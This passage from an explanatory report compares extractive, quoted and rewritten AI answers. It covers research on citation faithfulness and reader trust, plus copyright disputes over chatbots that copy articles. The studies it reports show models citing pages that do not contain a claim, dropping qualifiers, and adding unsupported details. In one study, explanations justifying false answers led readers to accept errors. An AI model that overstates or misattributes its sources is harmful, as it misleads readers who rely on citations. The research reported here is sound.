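Taking the inserted words from the source does not solve the problem. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested a program that replaced each of 28 incorrect references with the first mention of the person or thing it identified as correct, and it fixed only 16. In one summary about a North Korean ship held in Mexico, "they" seemed to mean that both the ship and its crew would soon be sent back. The program correctly limited this to the crew, but it wrote "the crew members' will soon be sent back", with a stray apostrophe.

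Extending the quote to include the previous sentence keeps the answer verbatim but makes it longer. A system can also put its additions in square brackets, as journalists do: "[The old alarm] missed nine emergencies." A program can then match the words outside the brackets to the source, and the reader knows to check the words inside them. Neither method helps when the choice of what to quote is misleading, as in the extract that leaves out that the test wards had fewer patients.

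### Exact quotes beside the model's own claims

A system can also have the model state each claim in its own words and attach a quote as evidence. The claim then makes sense on its own, but the quote has to prove it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how often the quote does.

They used four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in all: one asking for a fact, one about a specific patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the relevant sections once, and all fourteen models answered from the same selection. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each clinical claim. Each sentence that made a clinical claim then went through three checks:

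1. **Citation.** A program checks whether a citation follows the claim. A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it. The study calls the share of claims that pass "citation coverage", a term that elsewhere can mean the share of sentences whose citations fully support them.
2. **Wording.** The program looks for the quote in the cited section. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing and minor symbols, and allows an ellipsis if the pieces appear in the right order.
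3. **Support.** DeepSeek V4 Flash sees the question, the claim and the quotes that passed, and decides whether the quotes support every point of the claim.

The first column of figures gives the share of all quotes that passed the wording check. The other columns give the share of each model's claims that remained after each check.

| Model | Verbatim quotes (%) | Claims with a citation (%) | Claims with a verbatim quote (%) | Claims fully supported (%) |
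|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.8 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 |
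| GLM-5.2 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 78.8 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

The gap between exact quotation and support is clearest for Claude Opus 5. It attached quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Every quote was already verbatim, so more accurate copying could not have raised that figure.

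The three weakest models had trouble with citations. GLM-4.7 Flash sometimes gave none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 added closing remarks without a source. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so a reader would have to work out which quote belongs to which claim. That model's share of claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3% when the researchers let a citation count for up to five preceding claims.

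The exact percentages depend on the run and the judge. In two further runs, full support for Claude Opus 5 was 43.4% and 43.2%. Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all 30 verdicts of full support, but thought that four or five of the 30 claims the judge had marked as partially supported deserved full support. The reported rates may therefore be somewhat low. GPT-5 mini gave similar results as a judge, while Grok 4.3 was stricter. These effects are all far too small to explain the difference between 98.0% and 37.1%. The questions also favoured the models, since the guidelines were known to contain the answers.

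### Why the quotes fell short

In most of the shortfalls, the model added details that its quote did not contain. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower her risk of preeclampsia. Its quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention 12 weeks. GLM-5.2 gave the doses of two statins and said they could cut LDL cholesterol by at least half, but its quote contained neither the doses nor the figure. These errors are easy to miss because the quote is on the right subject and supports most of the sentence.

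If a claim both overstated the quote and added something to it, the judge had to call it an overstatement. The count of additions leaves out these claims, so the way the judge classified errors does not explain why additions were so common.

Long claims are harder to support because they usually make more points. Among Claude Opus 5's claims with a verbatim quote, 59.3% of those under 25 words were fully supported by their quotes, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more were. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%. Claude also wrote longer claims, but that explains little of the difference between the models. If Claude's claims had been distributed across the study's three length bands as GPT-5.4's were, its overall rate would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

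The main reason is that models often left out evidence they had already read. To test this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each partly supported claim that contained an addition, along with the sections available to the model that wrote it. DeepSeek had to copy out text supporting the whole claim, and a program checked that the text was verbatim. For Claude Opus 5, it found such text in 316 of 345 cases. Combining the study's counts accounts for all 658 of that model's claims:

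| Outcome | Claims by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Attached quotes fully supported the claim | 244 |
| The missing evidence was in the sections provided | 316 |
| The claim overstated its quote | 54 |
| DeepSeek found no evidence for the addition | 29 |
| The claim had no verbatim quote | 13 |
| The quote supported no part of the claim | 2 |

Adding the recovered evidence raises the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of the claims that the model's quotes failed to prove were faithful to the guidelines. A reader who sees only the quotes cannot tell a claim with missing evidence from an invented one. The recovery step relied on one model's judgement, but a system could run the same search before displaying an answer, attach the missing quotes, and flag any claims that remain unproven.

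Recovery helped the weakest models less. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 24.9% to 38.6%, because many of its claims had no verbatim quote and the search did not cover those claims.

Part of the problem was the prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" verbatim passage. In another run, the researchers asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim. Among claims with a verbatim quote, the share with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotes became about 27% longer. Among all claims, the share with full support rose from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5 mini and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5. Claude's gain is probably smaller than this, since its average over the three ordinary runs was 41.2%. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% on the same measure because it attached fewer verbatim quotes.

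Asking for complete evidence is clearly worthwhile, but nearly half of Claude's claims still lacked full support. Another remedy is to choose the evidence before writing the claim, as in Slobodkin and colleagues' method.

### Dropped qualifiers and misattributed claims

Many systems give only a link to a web page, so the reader has no quote to compare with the claim. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) audited such citations in *Verified Misguidance*. In March and April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search. They then had GPT-4o-mini compare 761,495 pieces of cited text with the pages they cited.

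| Verdict | Meaning | Citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim. | 61.2 |
| Amplified | The page makes the claim with less certainty or a narrower scope. | 7.1 |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite. | 1.1 |
| Misattributed | The page has related content, but about a different context. | 6.1 |
| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page. | 24.5 |

The study's main failure rate, 30.6%, combines only the last two verdicts. It excludes amplified claims, such as those that turn "may" into a plain statement or apply a narrow finding to everyone. Including every verdict except "supported" would raise it to 38.8%.

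Amplified claims were about as common as the overstatements in the guideline study, where roughly 6% of claims with a verbatim quote overstated it, though "amplified" also covers some added steps and numbers. Evidently, a model can still overstate a quote it attaches. But the quote lets a reader see "may" in the source and "should" in the claim, which a link to a long page does not.

Misattribution is closer to quoting out of context. An example would be citing a sentence about the old alarm at Northgate to support a claim about the new one. A program that only checks whether the sentence appears on the page would accept the citation.

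The "fabricated" verdict can be too harsh. Seo and colleagues give the example of GPT-5 citing a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die. The figure does not appear on the page, so the audit counted it as fabricated. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

1 − 0.921 / 146.6 = 0.994

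The model had correctly calculated the number from the page's figures. It should have shown its working, but this is very different from inventing a number.

The comparison between companies is also uncertain. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the audit took the two sentences before each citation, which may include one that the citation was not meant to support. For Anthropic's Claude models, it used a field called "cited_text". In Anthropic's citation feature for documents, the software copies the cited text from the source. If web search works the same way, the audit checked copied text against the page it came from. That would help explain why Claude's failure rate was 12.9%, while the other companies' rates ranged from 28.2% to 43.8%.

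### Exact copies of poor sources

A quote can be complete, in context and fully support the claim, yet come from a source that nobody should rely on. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog and repeated its warning of dizziness, fatigue and bleeding almost word for word. Seo and colleagues gave the citation the highest score for faithfulness and the lowest for the suitability of its source. The warning may well be sound despite the low score, which depends on the subject and the kind of publisher, not on whether the page is right. But the quote would have matched the blog just as well if the blog had told donors that a hard workout was safe.

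By this measure, 27.1% of all citations came from unsuitable sources. The rate was 38.3% for medical, legal and financial pages and 21.1% for the rest. The study's figures imply that at least 28% of the citations that passed the faithfulness test also came from unsuitable sources, slightly more than the overall rate.

A reliable source can also go out of date. *Verifiable by Construction* uses a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease, along with newer ones on blood pressure and cholesterol. The 2019 guideline supplied 75 of the 222 questions. A quote from it could pass all three checks even if a later guideline had changed the advice, because none of the checks compares one guideline with another. A system could show each source's date beside the quote, but readers could not tell from the date alone whether newer advice exists.

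Readers cannot check a quote against a source that is no longer available. In the web audit, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, pointed to pages that the researchers could not reach. GPT-5 cited a US government climate assessment whose website had gone offline in June 2025, months before the test. A stored copy would let readers check the quote, but it would also let a system go on quoting a document that its publisher had corrected or withdrawn. The quote would still match the stored copy, so the system has to track corrections and new editions separately.

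## What readers gain and lose when answers stay close to the source

Readers want answers that are easy to use and to check, and copying the source's words helps more with checking than with use. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues measured both by having people rate and check answers of all five kinds, from plain source text to free rewriting.

### Seven systems and 480 questions

Five of the seven systems in the comparison worked from the same quotes, and each produced one kind of answer: extractive, quoted, paraphrased, entailed or abstractive. GPT-4 wrote ten quoted answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks, which probably made the quoted answers stiffer than necessary. GPT-4 then turned that answer into a paraphrase, a shorter entailed answer and an abstractive answer with extra information. Differences in the ratings therefore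 come mostly from the rewriting.

In the sixth system, GPT-4 + Vertex, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex software then looked for passages to support each sentence. The seventh was Google's Gemini app, which adds at least some of its citations after writing the answer. The researchers collected its answers in August and September 2024. All seven systems are out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The differences between kinds of answer are more likely to still apply, because they depend partly on how people read.

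The 480 questions were of four kinds:

- **Web searches** that people had typed into Google.
- **Explanations for a child**, which put "Explain to a third-grader" in front of such searches.
- **Multi-step questions**, which need facts from several passages.
- **Medical questions** from consumers, with passages from the health website WebMD.

Thirty-one annotators rated each answer's fluency and perceived utility from 1 to 3. They also judged citation precision, the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence, and citation coverage, the share of sentences whose claims are all supported. They did not check whether an answer was true. They scored utility with the citation markers removed, so the utility scores exclude any value readers place on being able to check an answer.

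The table shows average answer length and citation quality, calculated from the study's counts. Extractive answers have complete coverage by definition, since each answer is its own evidence.

| System | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported (%) | Sentences with inadequate citations (%) | Sentences with no citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Quoted | 57 | 90.3 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
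| Paraphrased | 60 | 88.7 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Entailed | 33 | 85.2 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76.2 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | 34 | 43.5 | 18.3 | 38.3 |
| Gemini | 48 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 69.7 |

Worledge and colleagues report coverage of 43.4% for GPT-4 + Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini. These figures are probably averages over the four kinds of question.

Inadequate citations are harder to notice than missing ones. Entailed answers had nearly four times as many sentences with inadequate citations as quoted answers did, although their overall coverage was only five points lower.

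Citation precision was between 95% and 100% for the five systems that started from quotes, and much lower for the other two. When the researchers reviewed samples by hand, they found genuine errors in 3 of 1,383 citations from quoted answers, compared with 23 of 998 from entailed answers, 34 of 193 from GPT-4 + Vertex and 28 of 244 from Gemini. All three errors in the quoted answers were quotes taken out of context. One answer about Indian property law, for example, quoted a statement from an exam question that asked students whether it was correct.

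Fluency and perceived utility moved in the opposite direction. Extractive answers scored lowest on both because they were lists of snippets with no transitions and a lot of irrelevant text. Quoted answers scored significantly better, and paraphrased answers scored better still. Entailed answers brought a larger gain in utility than paraphrased answers had. Gemini scored about as well as entailed answers on both measures.

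Worledge and colleagues report that utility was more than 200% higher for GPT-4 + Vertex than for extractive answers. The largest possible increase on a scale from 1 to 3 is 200%, so this figure must come from a rescaled rating or mean something other than a plain increase. The order of the systems is safer to rely on than the percentage.

### How long checking takes

The annotators' software timed how long they took to decide whether the citations supported everything in a sentence. Because some people read faster than others, the study compared each time with the same person's average for quoted answers:

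relative time = seconds for this sentence / the annotator's mean seconds per quoted sentence

An annotator who usually needs 20 seconds for a quoted sentence and takes 30 for a paraphrased one has a relative time of 1.5.

Paraphrasing the quotes raised checking time by over 40%. Sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. Its answers had 3.1 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 in quoted answers, but the number of citations explains only part of the delay. Gemini's answers had one citation per cited sentence and still took longer to check than any of the answers built from quotes. Checking time also rose with rewording when the citations fully supported the sentence, so errors explain only part of the extra time.

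When every sentence had a citation, annotators took at least as long to check whole entailed and abstractive answers as quoted ones, even though the quoted answers had far more words. Whole paraphrased answers took particularly long for their place on the scale, probably because they are as long as quoted answers but lack quotation marks to guide the eye.

The advantage of quoted answers depends on the annotators in the study having been told that they could trust every quotation to match its source word for word. Readers without that assurance would also have to compare the words, which would reduce the time saved. A program that looks up or verifies each quote can give the same assurance. The annotators also saw the source passages beside the answer, with the quotes highlighted. Searching a long web page for the right sentence would take longer for any kind of answer.

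### Missing conclusions, excess length and difficult words

Most quoted answers were useful. Only 19% to 31% of those sampled, depending on the kind of question, received less than the top mark for utility. The table shows the main faults in the rest, and an answer could have more than one.

| Kind of question | Below the top mark (%) | Too long (% of these) | No conclusion (% of these) | Unsuitable style (% of these) |
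|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 31 | 37.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Explanation for a child | 28 | 43.6 | 7.7 | 71.8 |
| Multi-step | 26 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Medical | 19 | 80.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

One multi-step question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer identified one director as Argentine and the other as British but never said "no". The paraphrase didn't either, and it blurred the facts the reader needed by describing Reg Traviss, the British director, as known for his work in the British film industry, which could be true of a director from anywhere. Only the entailed answer stated the conclusion. Across multi-step questions, paraphrased answers had no more utility than quoted ones, and utility rose only when the model could draw an inference.

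Answer length followed the same pattern on medical questions. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system strung together nine quotes totaling about 140 words, including instructions for using a test strip. The entailed answer was under 70 words. Paraphrasing cannot fix this because a paraphrase has to keep all the information. Paraphrased answers were on average three words longer than quoted ones.

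But quotation only partly explains the length. One of the nine quotes, "Give yourself a blood sugar test as often as your doctor advises", answers the question in 12 words, so a system that selected better could have been both brief and verbatim. The shorter rewrite departed from the source by advising readers to "consider" a continuous glucose monitor, whereas the source only described what happens if they choose one.

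Difficult vocabulary is the only one of the three losses that paraphrase can largely repair. The quoted explanation of how the Episcopal Church is organised kept the words "bicameral", "synodical" and "interim", which few eight-year-olds know. The paraphrase replaced them with everyday language, such as "a big meeting called the General Convention". The entailed answer was simpler still and compared the church to a big team. Utility rose at each step for the children's questions. But the entailed answer also replaced the source's statement that the church emphasises shared authority with the stronger claim that members "make sure everyone agrees".

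Some quoted answers were awkward because a quote did not fit the sentence around it. One said that there would be no next film "as 'Ascendent, but the film never saw the light of day'". Of the quoted answers that scored below the top mark for fluency, 91.4% had a paraphrase that received the top mark. Of those that scored below the top mark for utility, 65.4% had a paraphrase that received it and 89.6% had an entailed answer that did. The benefit of rewriting is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the low marks were probably too harsh and would have risen on a second rating anyway.

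A quote can also leave out the fact the reader asked for. When asked who played Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the system quoted a sentence that referred to the actress only as "she". Another of its passages named Elaine Stritch, as did the abstractive answer.

In a sample of 300 web searches and children's questions, the systems that started from quotes gave no answer to 44, mostly because the search had not found a useful passage. Gemini declined 13 and GPT-4 + Vertex declined 4. When another 300 questions were supplied with suitable passages, the systems that started from quotes answered all of them, while Gemini declined 42. How many questions these systems leave unanswered therefore depends heavily on whether the search finds a suitable passage.

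### Does usefulness fall as citations improve?

An earlier audit seems to show a very strong conflict between accurate citations and useful answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Thirty-four annotators rated the answers' utility from 1 to 5, again before seeing the citations, and then checked the cited pages. BLEU, in the last column, measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with the text that supports it.

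| Search engine | Perceived utility | Citation precision (%) | Citation coverage (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5 | 58.7 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6 | 11.1 | 28.6 |

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between utility and citation precision, close to the minimum of −1. They suggest that copying explains this, since copied text nearly always agrees with its source but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely followed two web pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

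The explanation is plausible, but a correlation calculated from four averages is weak evidence for it. If utility and precision were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four data points, so a value at least as far from zero as −0.96 would occur 4% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to slightly above 0. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.78, which could easily be chance with only three engines.

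The engines also differed in other ways, with NeevaAI declining 22.7% of the questions and YouChat leaving most of its sentences without adequate citations. The utility ratings span only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The correlation measures how consistently the averages line up, so it can be near −1 even when the loss of usefulness is small. Coverage, which matters more to someone checking a whole answer, does not consistently conflict with utility. Among the three engines other than YouChat, higher coverage went with higher utility.

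Breaking the results down by question type gives a better test of the copying explanation. On essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, the correlation was −0.94. On factual questions with short answers, it was about 0 when the answer came from a paragraph, −0.34 when it came from a table and −0.56 when it came from a list. Each value again comes from only four engines, so it is unreliable alone, but together the values fit the idea that copying makes answers less useful mainly when no page contains a ready-made answer.

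### Trust and the detection of errors

These ratings don't measure whether readers notice when an answer is wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people. Each person judged 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were false. One group could consult the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program picked from it, and the last saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

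The study's averages also reveal roughly how many false answers each group caught. If c is the share of correct answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers that they rejected, then

accuracy = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × w

acceptance = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × (1 − w)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2w − 1)

With explanations, accuracy was 80.8% and acceptance 86.5%, so w is about 41%. The table applies the same calculation to all three groups.

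| Evidence shown | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers caught, calculated (%) | Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 74 | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 81 | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 41 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes they made did. People who read explanations trusted the AI most and were the worst at catching its errors. They accepted nearly every answer, including most of the false ones. People who read excerpts worked faster than those who had the full article and caught at least about as many errors, without trusting the AI significantly more.

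The comparison was unfair to the explanations, because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, even false ones. Explanations that gave the case for and against each answer might do less harm. When answers summarised or listed several points, people given excerpts accepted fewer of them than people given the full article. They also tended to be less accurate, though that difference could be chance. They may have rejected correct answers because the three paragraphs they saw were not enough to confirm them. Quotes that prove only part of a claim, which were common in the guideline study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, could likewise lead careful readers to reject correct claims.

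Citations can raise trust before anyone reads them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Random citations lowered trust, so at least some readers noticed they were irrelevant.

Source labels had much weaker effects in a larger experiment. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots included source icons or a statement of the AI's confidence. These had only small effects on first impressions, and the effects on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

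Participants were poor at recognising errors from the screenshot alone. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though one wrong answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. Participants could not open the sources, so the experiment does not show whether reading them would have helped. In separate interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found a preference for excerpts and pull quotes, which showed exactly what the AI had taken from a source and were easier to check.

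Making quotes easier to check can also raise trust, but higher trust doesn't show that people catch more errors. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 26 creative professionals edited scripts about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. In one version, coloured underlines showed how closely each quote matched its source, and a click opened the document at the right place. Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7.

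Participants also moved the pointer over citations and quotes about six times as often, 21.3 times each compared with 3.5. But 94.6% of these movements were over the underlines, which the ordinary version did not have. They used the ordinary citation markers less, about 1.2 times each. They opened more source documents, 2.6 instead of 1.8, but that difference could be due to chance.

A manual review confirmed that 79 of the 84 quotes underlined in yellow or red were wrong, including 37 that were invented and 36 that were misattributed. The study did not measure whether participants noticed these errors in their scripts. A green underline could also mislead readers who assume a claim is sound because its words match the source. One participant described the quotes as "a big wall of text", so showing more evidence can make an answer harder to read.

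More detailed evidence can instead lower people's trust in AI. *PaperTrail*, a system by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), splits an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims, then marks the claims that lack support and the points the answer leaves out. When 26 researchers used it to edit AI-written text, they trusted the AI less than with ordinary citations but changed the text by about the same amount. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the similar amount of editing to limited time and the mental effort of using a crowded display.

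Trust rose in one of these small studies and fell in the other, and neither shows that readers corrected more errors. Developers should therefore test quotes by planting false claims and counting how many of them readers catch, as Irons and colleagues did. Their results support showing readers the source text rather than an AI's argument for its own answer, but the answers they tested were short and the source articles were easy to read.

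### Matching the kind of answer to the task

People choose between search engines and chatbots partly by what is at stake. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people in 2024 about where they would look for help with a medical problem, taxes, trivia or explaining science to a young niece. Those who had used both preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for research-heavy tasks with lower stakes. They valued search engines for the variety and reliability of their sources, and chatbots for convenience and personalised answers. The chatbots in the survey did not give citations, so preferences may have changed now that many do.

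Developers seem to adapt less to the task. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that the way systems present evidence varies little between tasks, and that in-line citations are one of the two most common styles for every task. The table combines recommendations by Worledge and colleagues with conclusions drawn from the ratings and examples above.

| Task | Suitable answer | Reason |
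|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant passages in case law, patient histories or research papers | Extractive or quoted | An expert needs the exact words and will draw the conclusions. |
| Looking up a rule or fact that one sentence states | Quoted | Copying costs little usefulness and makes checking fast. |
| Comparing facts from several sources | Entailed, with the quotes attached | Neither quotation nor paraphrase supplies the conclusion. |
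| Writing clinical notes or simplifying a contract | Paraphrased or entailed, with expert review | The wording has to change, but errors are costly. |
| Brainstorming or writing a slogan | Abstractive | The user wants new ideas, and a mistake does little harm. |

Worledge and colleagues suggest combining approaches in one answer by quoting the most important information and writing the rest more freely, as journalists do. For the question about the two films, a system could write, "No. Enrique Dawi 'was an Argentine film director', while Reg Traviss 'is a British film director'." This answer states the conclusion, and the reader has only two short quotes to check.

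Simplification is harder to combine with quotation because the reader cannot follow the original wording. A patient who needs a plainer version of a medical record may not be able to check that version against the original. Until rewriting becomes more reliable, a clinician should check it before the patient relies on it.

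## Copyright and attribution limits on copied text

Copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts it reports. Extractive grounding keeps an answer faithful by reusing that protected wording. If a newspaper had published the invented passage about night-shift nurses, anyone could report its finding in their own words. A system that copied the whole passage would be less likely to distort the finding but more likely to infringe the newspaper's copyright.

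The copyright risk depends on whose text the system copies. A hospital needs no permission to quote guidelines it wrote, and an open licence such as Creative Commons Attribution allows copying as long as the copier credits the author. The main disputes involve news articles and reference works, whose publishers depend on people visiting their sites.

Many lawsuits against AI companies also concern text that a model reproduces from its training data. In the case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (Rijo, 2026). That low rate doesn't apply to extractive grounding, because the source is in the prompt and the system is supposed to copy it.

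### What quotation rules take into account

In the United States, fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. European Union law has a list of specific exceptions instead, including one for quotation.

| | US fair use | EU quotation exception |
|---|---|---|
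| Length | There is no fixed limit. Courts consider how much the copier took and how important that part was. | The quotation may be only as long as its purpose requires. |
| Purpose | A new purpose helps the copier. Serving the same purpose as the original counts against them. | The law gives criticism and review as examples. |
| Attribution | This is not one of the four factors, so naming the source does not excuse the copying. | The copier must name the source and author unless that is impossible. |
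| Substitution | Harm to the original's market counts against the copier. | The quotation must follow fair practice and not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work. |

The number of words copied is, on its own, a poor guide to whether copying is fair use. In 1985, the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, partly because the words came from the heart of the book. In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs' experts managed to extract 16% of the text they targeted, and an appeals court still found fair use. Google Books showed short snippets to help people find books, and the snippets were a poor substitute for reading the books themselves.

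These rules probably favour answers that combine quotes with the model's own claims. A quote that supports a claim has a purpose of its own, and a developer can argue that it is only as long as it needs to be. An answer made entirely of copied passages contains no claim for them to support, so it is harder to defend as quotation, especially if it gives readers everything they wanted from the article.

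### Lawsuits over answers from retrieved articles

In October 2024, the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity, a company whose "answer engine" writes responses from retrieved articles and web pages. They accuse it of copying "massive amounts" of their articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). The main ruling in *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, in August 2025, was that a New York court could hear the case, but it did not decide whether the answers infringe copyright. The two sides then began exchanging evidence. The final deadline for expert evidence is October 2026, according to *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

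Britannica (2025) similarly alleges in its complaint that Perplexity's answers are often verbatim or nearly verbatim copies, summaries or abridgements of its content. Perplexity replies that nobody can copyright facts. In a motion to dismiss suits by *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, it argued that the newspapers had alleged supporting facts for only 6 of 3,240 works and had given only 11 examples of substantially similar answers. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* reports that Perplexity also blamed any infringement on users' prompts. That argument would be harder to make if the developer had built the system to display source text in every answer.

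The ruling in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* is more informative. News and magazine publishers sued Cohere, an AI company whose Command models can retrieve articles and use them in answers. They allege that the answers include full copies, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries" that take the place of the article. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim over summaries, arguing that its models put facts into new sentences, but the judge refused in November 2025.

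According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling, the judge compared only the original elements of the publishers' presentation of the facts, not the facts themselves. She relied on 75 examples of Command's answers. By the publishers' account, 50 copied text verbatim and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. Some reproduced several whole paragraphs. She declined to set a minimum amount of copying below which a claim must fail.

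The ruling only allows the publishers' claims to proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to infringement. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a summary with no copied phrases could infringe, since all 75 examples allegedly contained some verbatim copying. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) reports that investigators working for the publishers had obtained the examples. Answers from ordinary use would be stronger evidence at trial.

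The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft argue that an answer based on a retrieved article delivers news to readers, just as the article does, so the copying has no new purpose. They also deny that putting an article online gives AI companies an implied licence to use it. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises these arguments from a brief filed on 23 October 2026. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

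### Whether a close summary is safer

*Like Company v. Google* deals most directly with rewording. Like Company runs a free Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton and says that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles without permission. Like Company bases its claim on the EU press publishers' right rather than on copyright in the articles. That right lets press publishers control the online use of their publications by companies such as Google, but it does not cover hyperlinks, individual words or very short extracts.

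A Hungarian court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who gives the Court independent advice, published his opinion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, he would have the Court consider two things:

1. **Access.** Did the chatbot obtain the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall?
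2. **Expression.** Does the answer only report facts from the article, or does it reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original?

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that either of the two could be enough for infringement, and that paraphrasing an article does not by itself protect the provider. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly allow chatbots to reuse them. His opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled.

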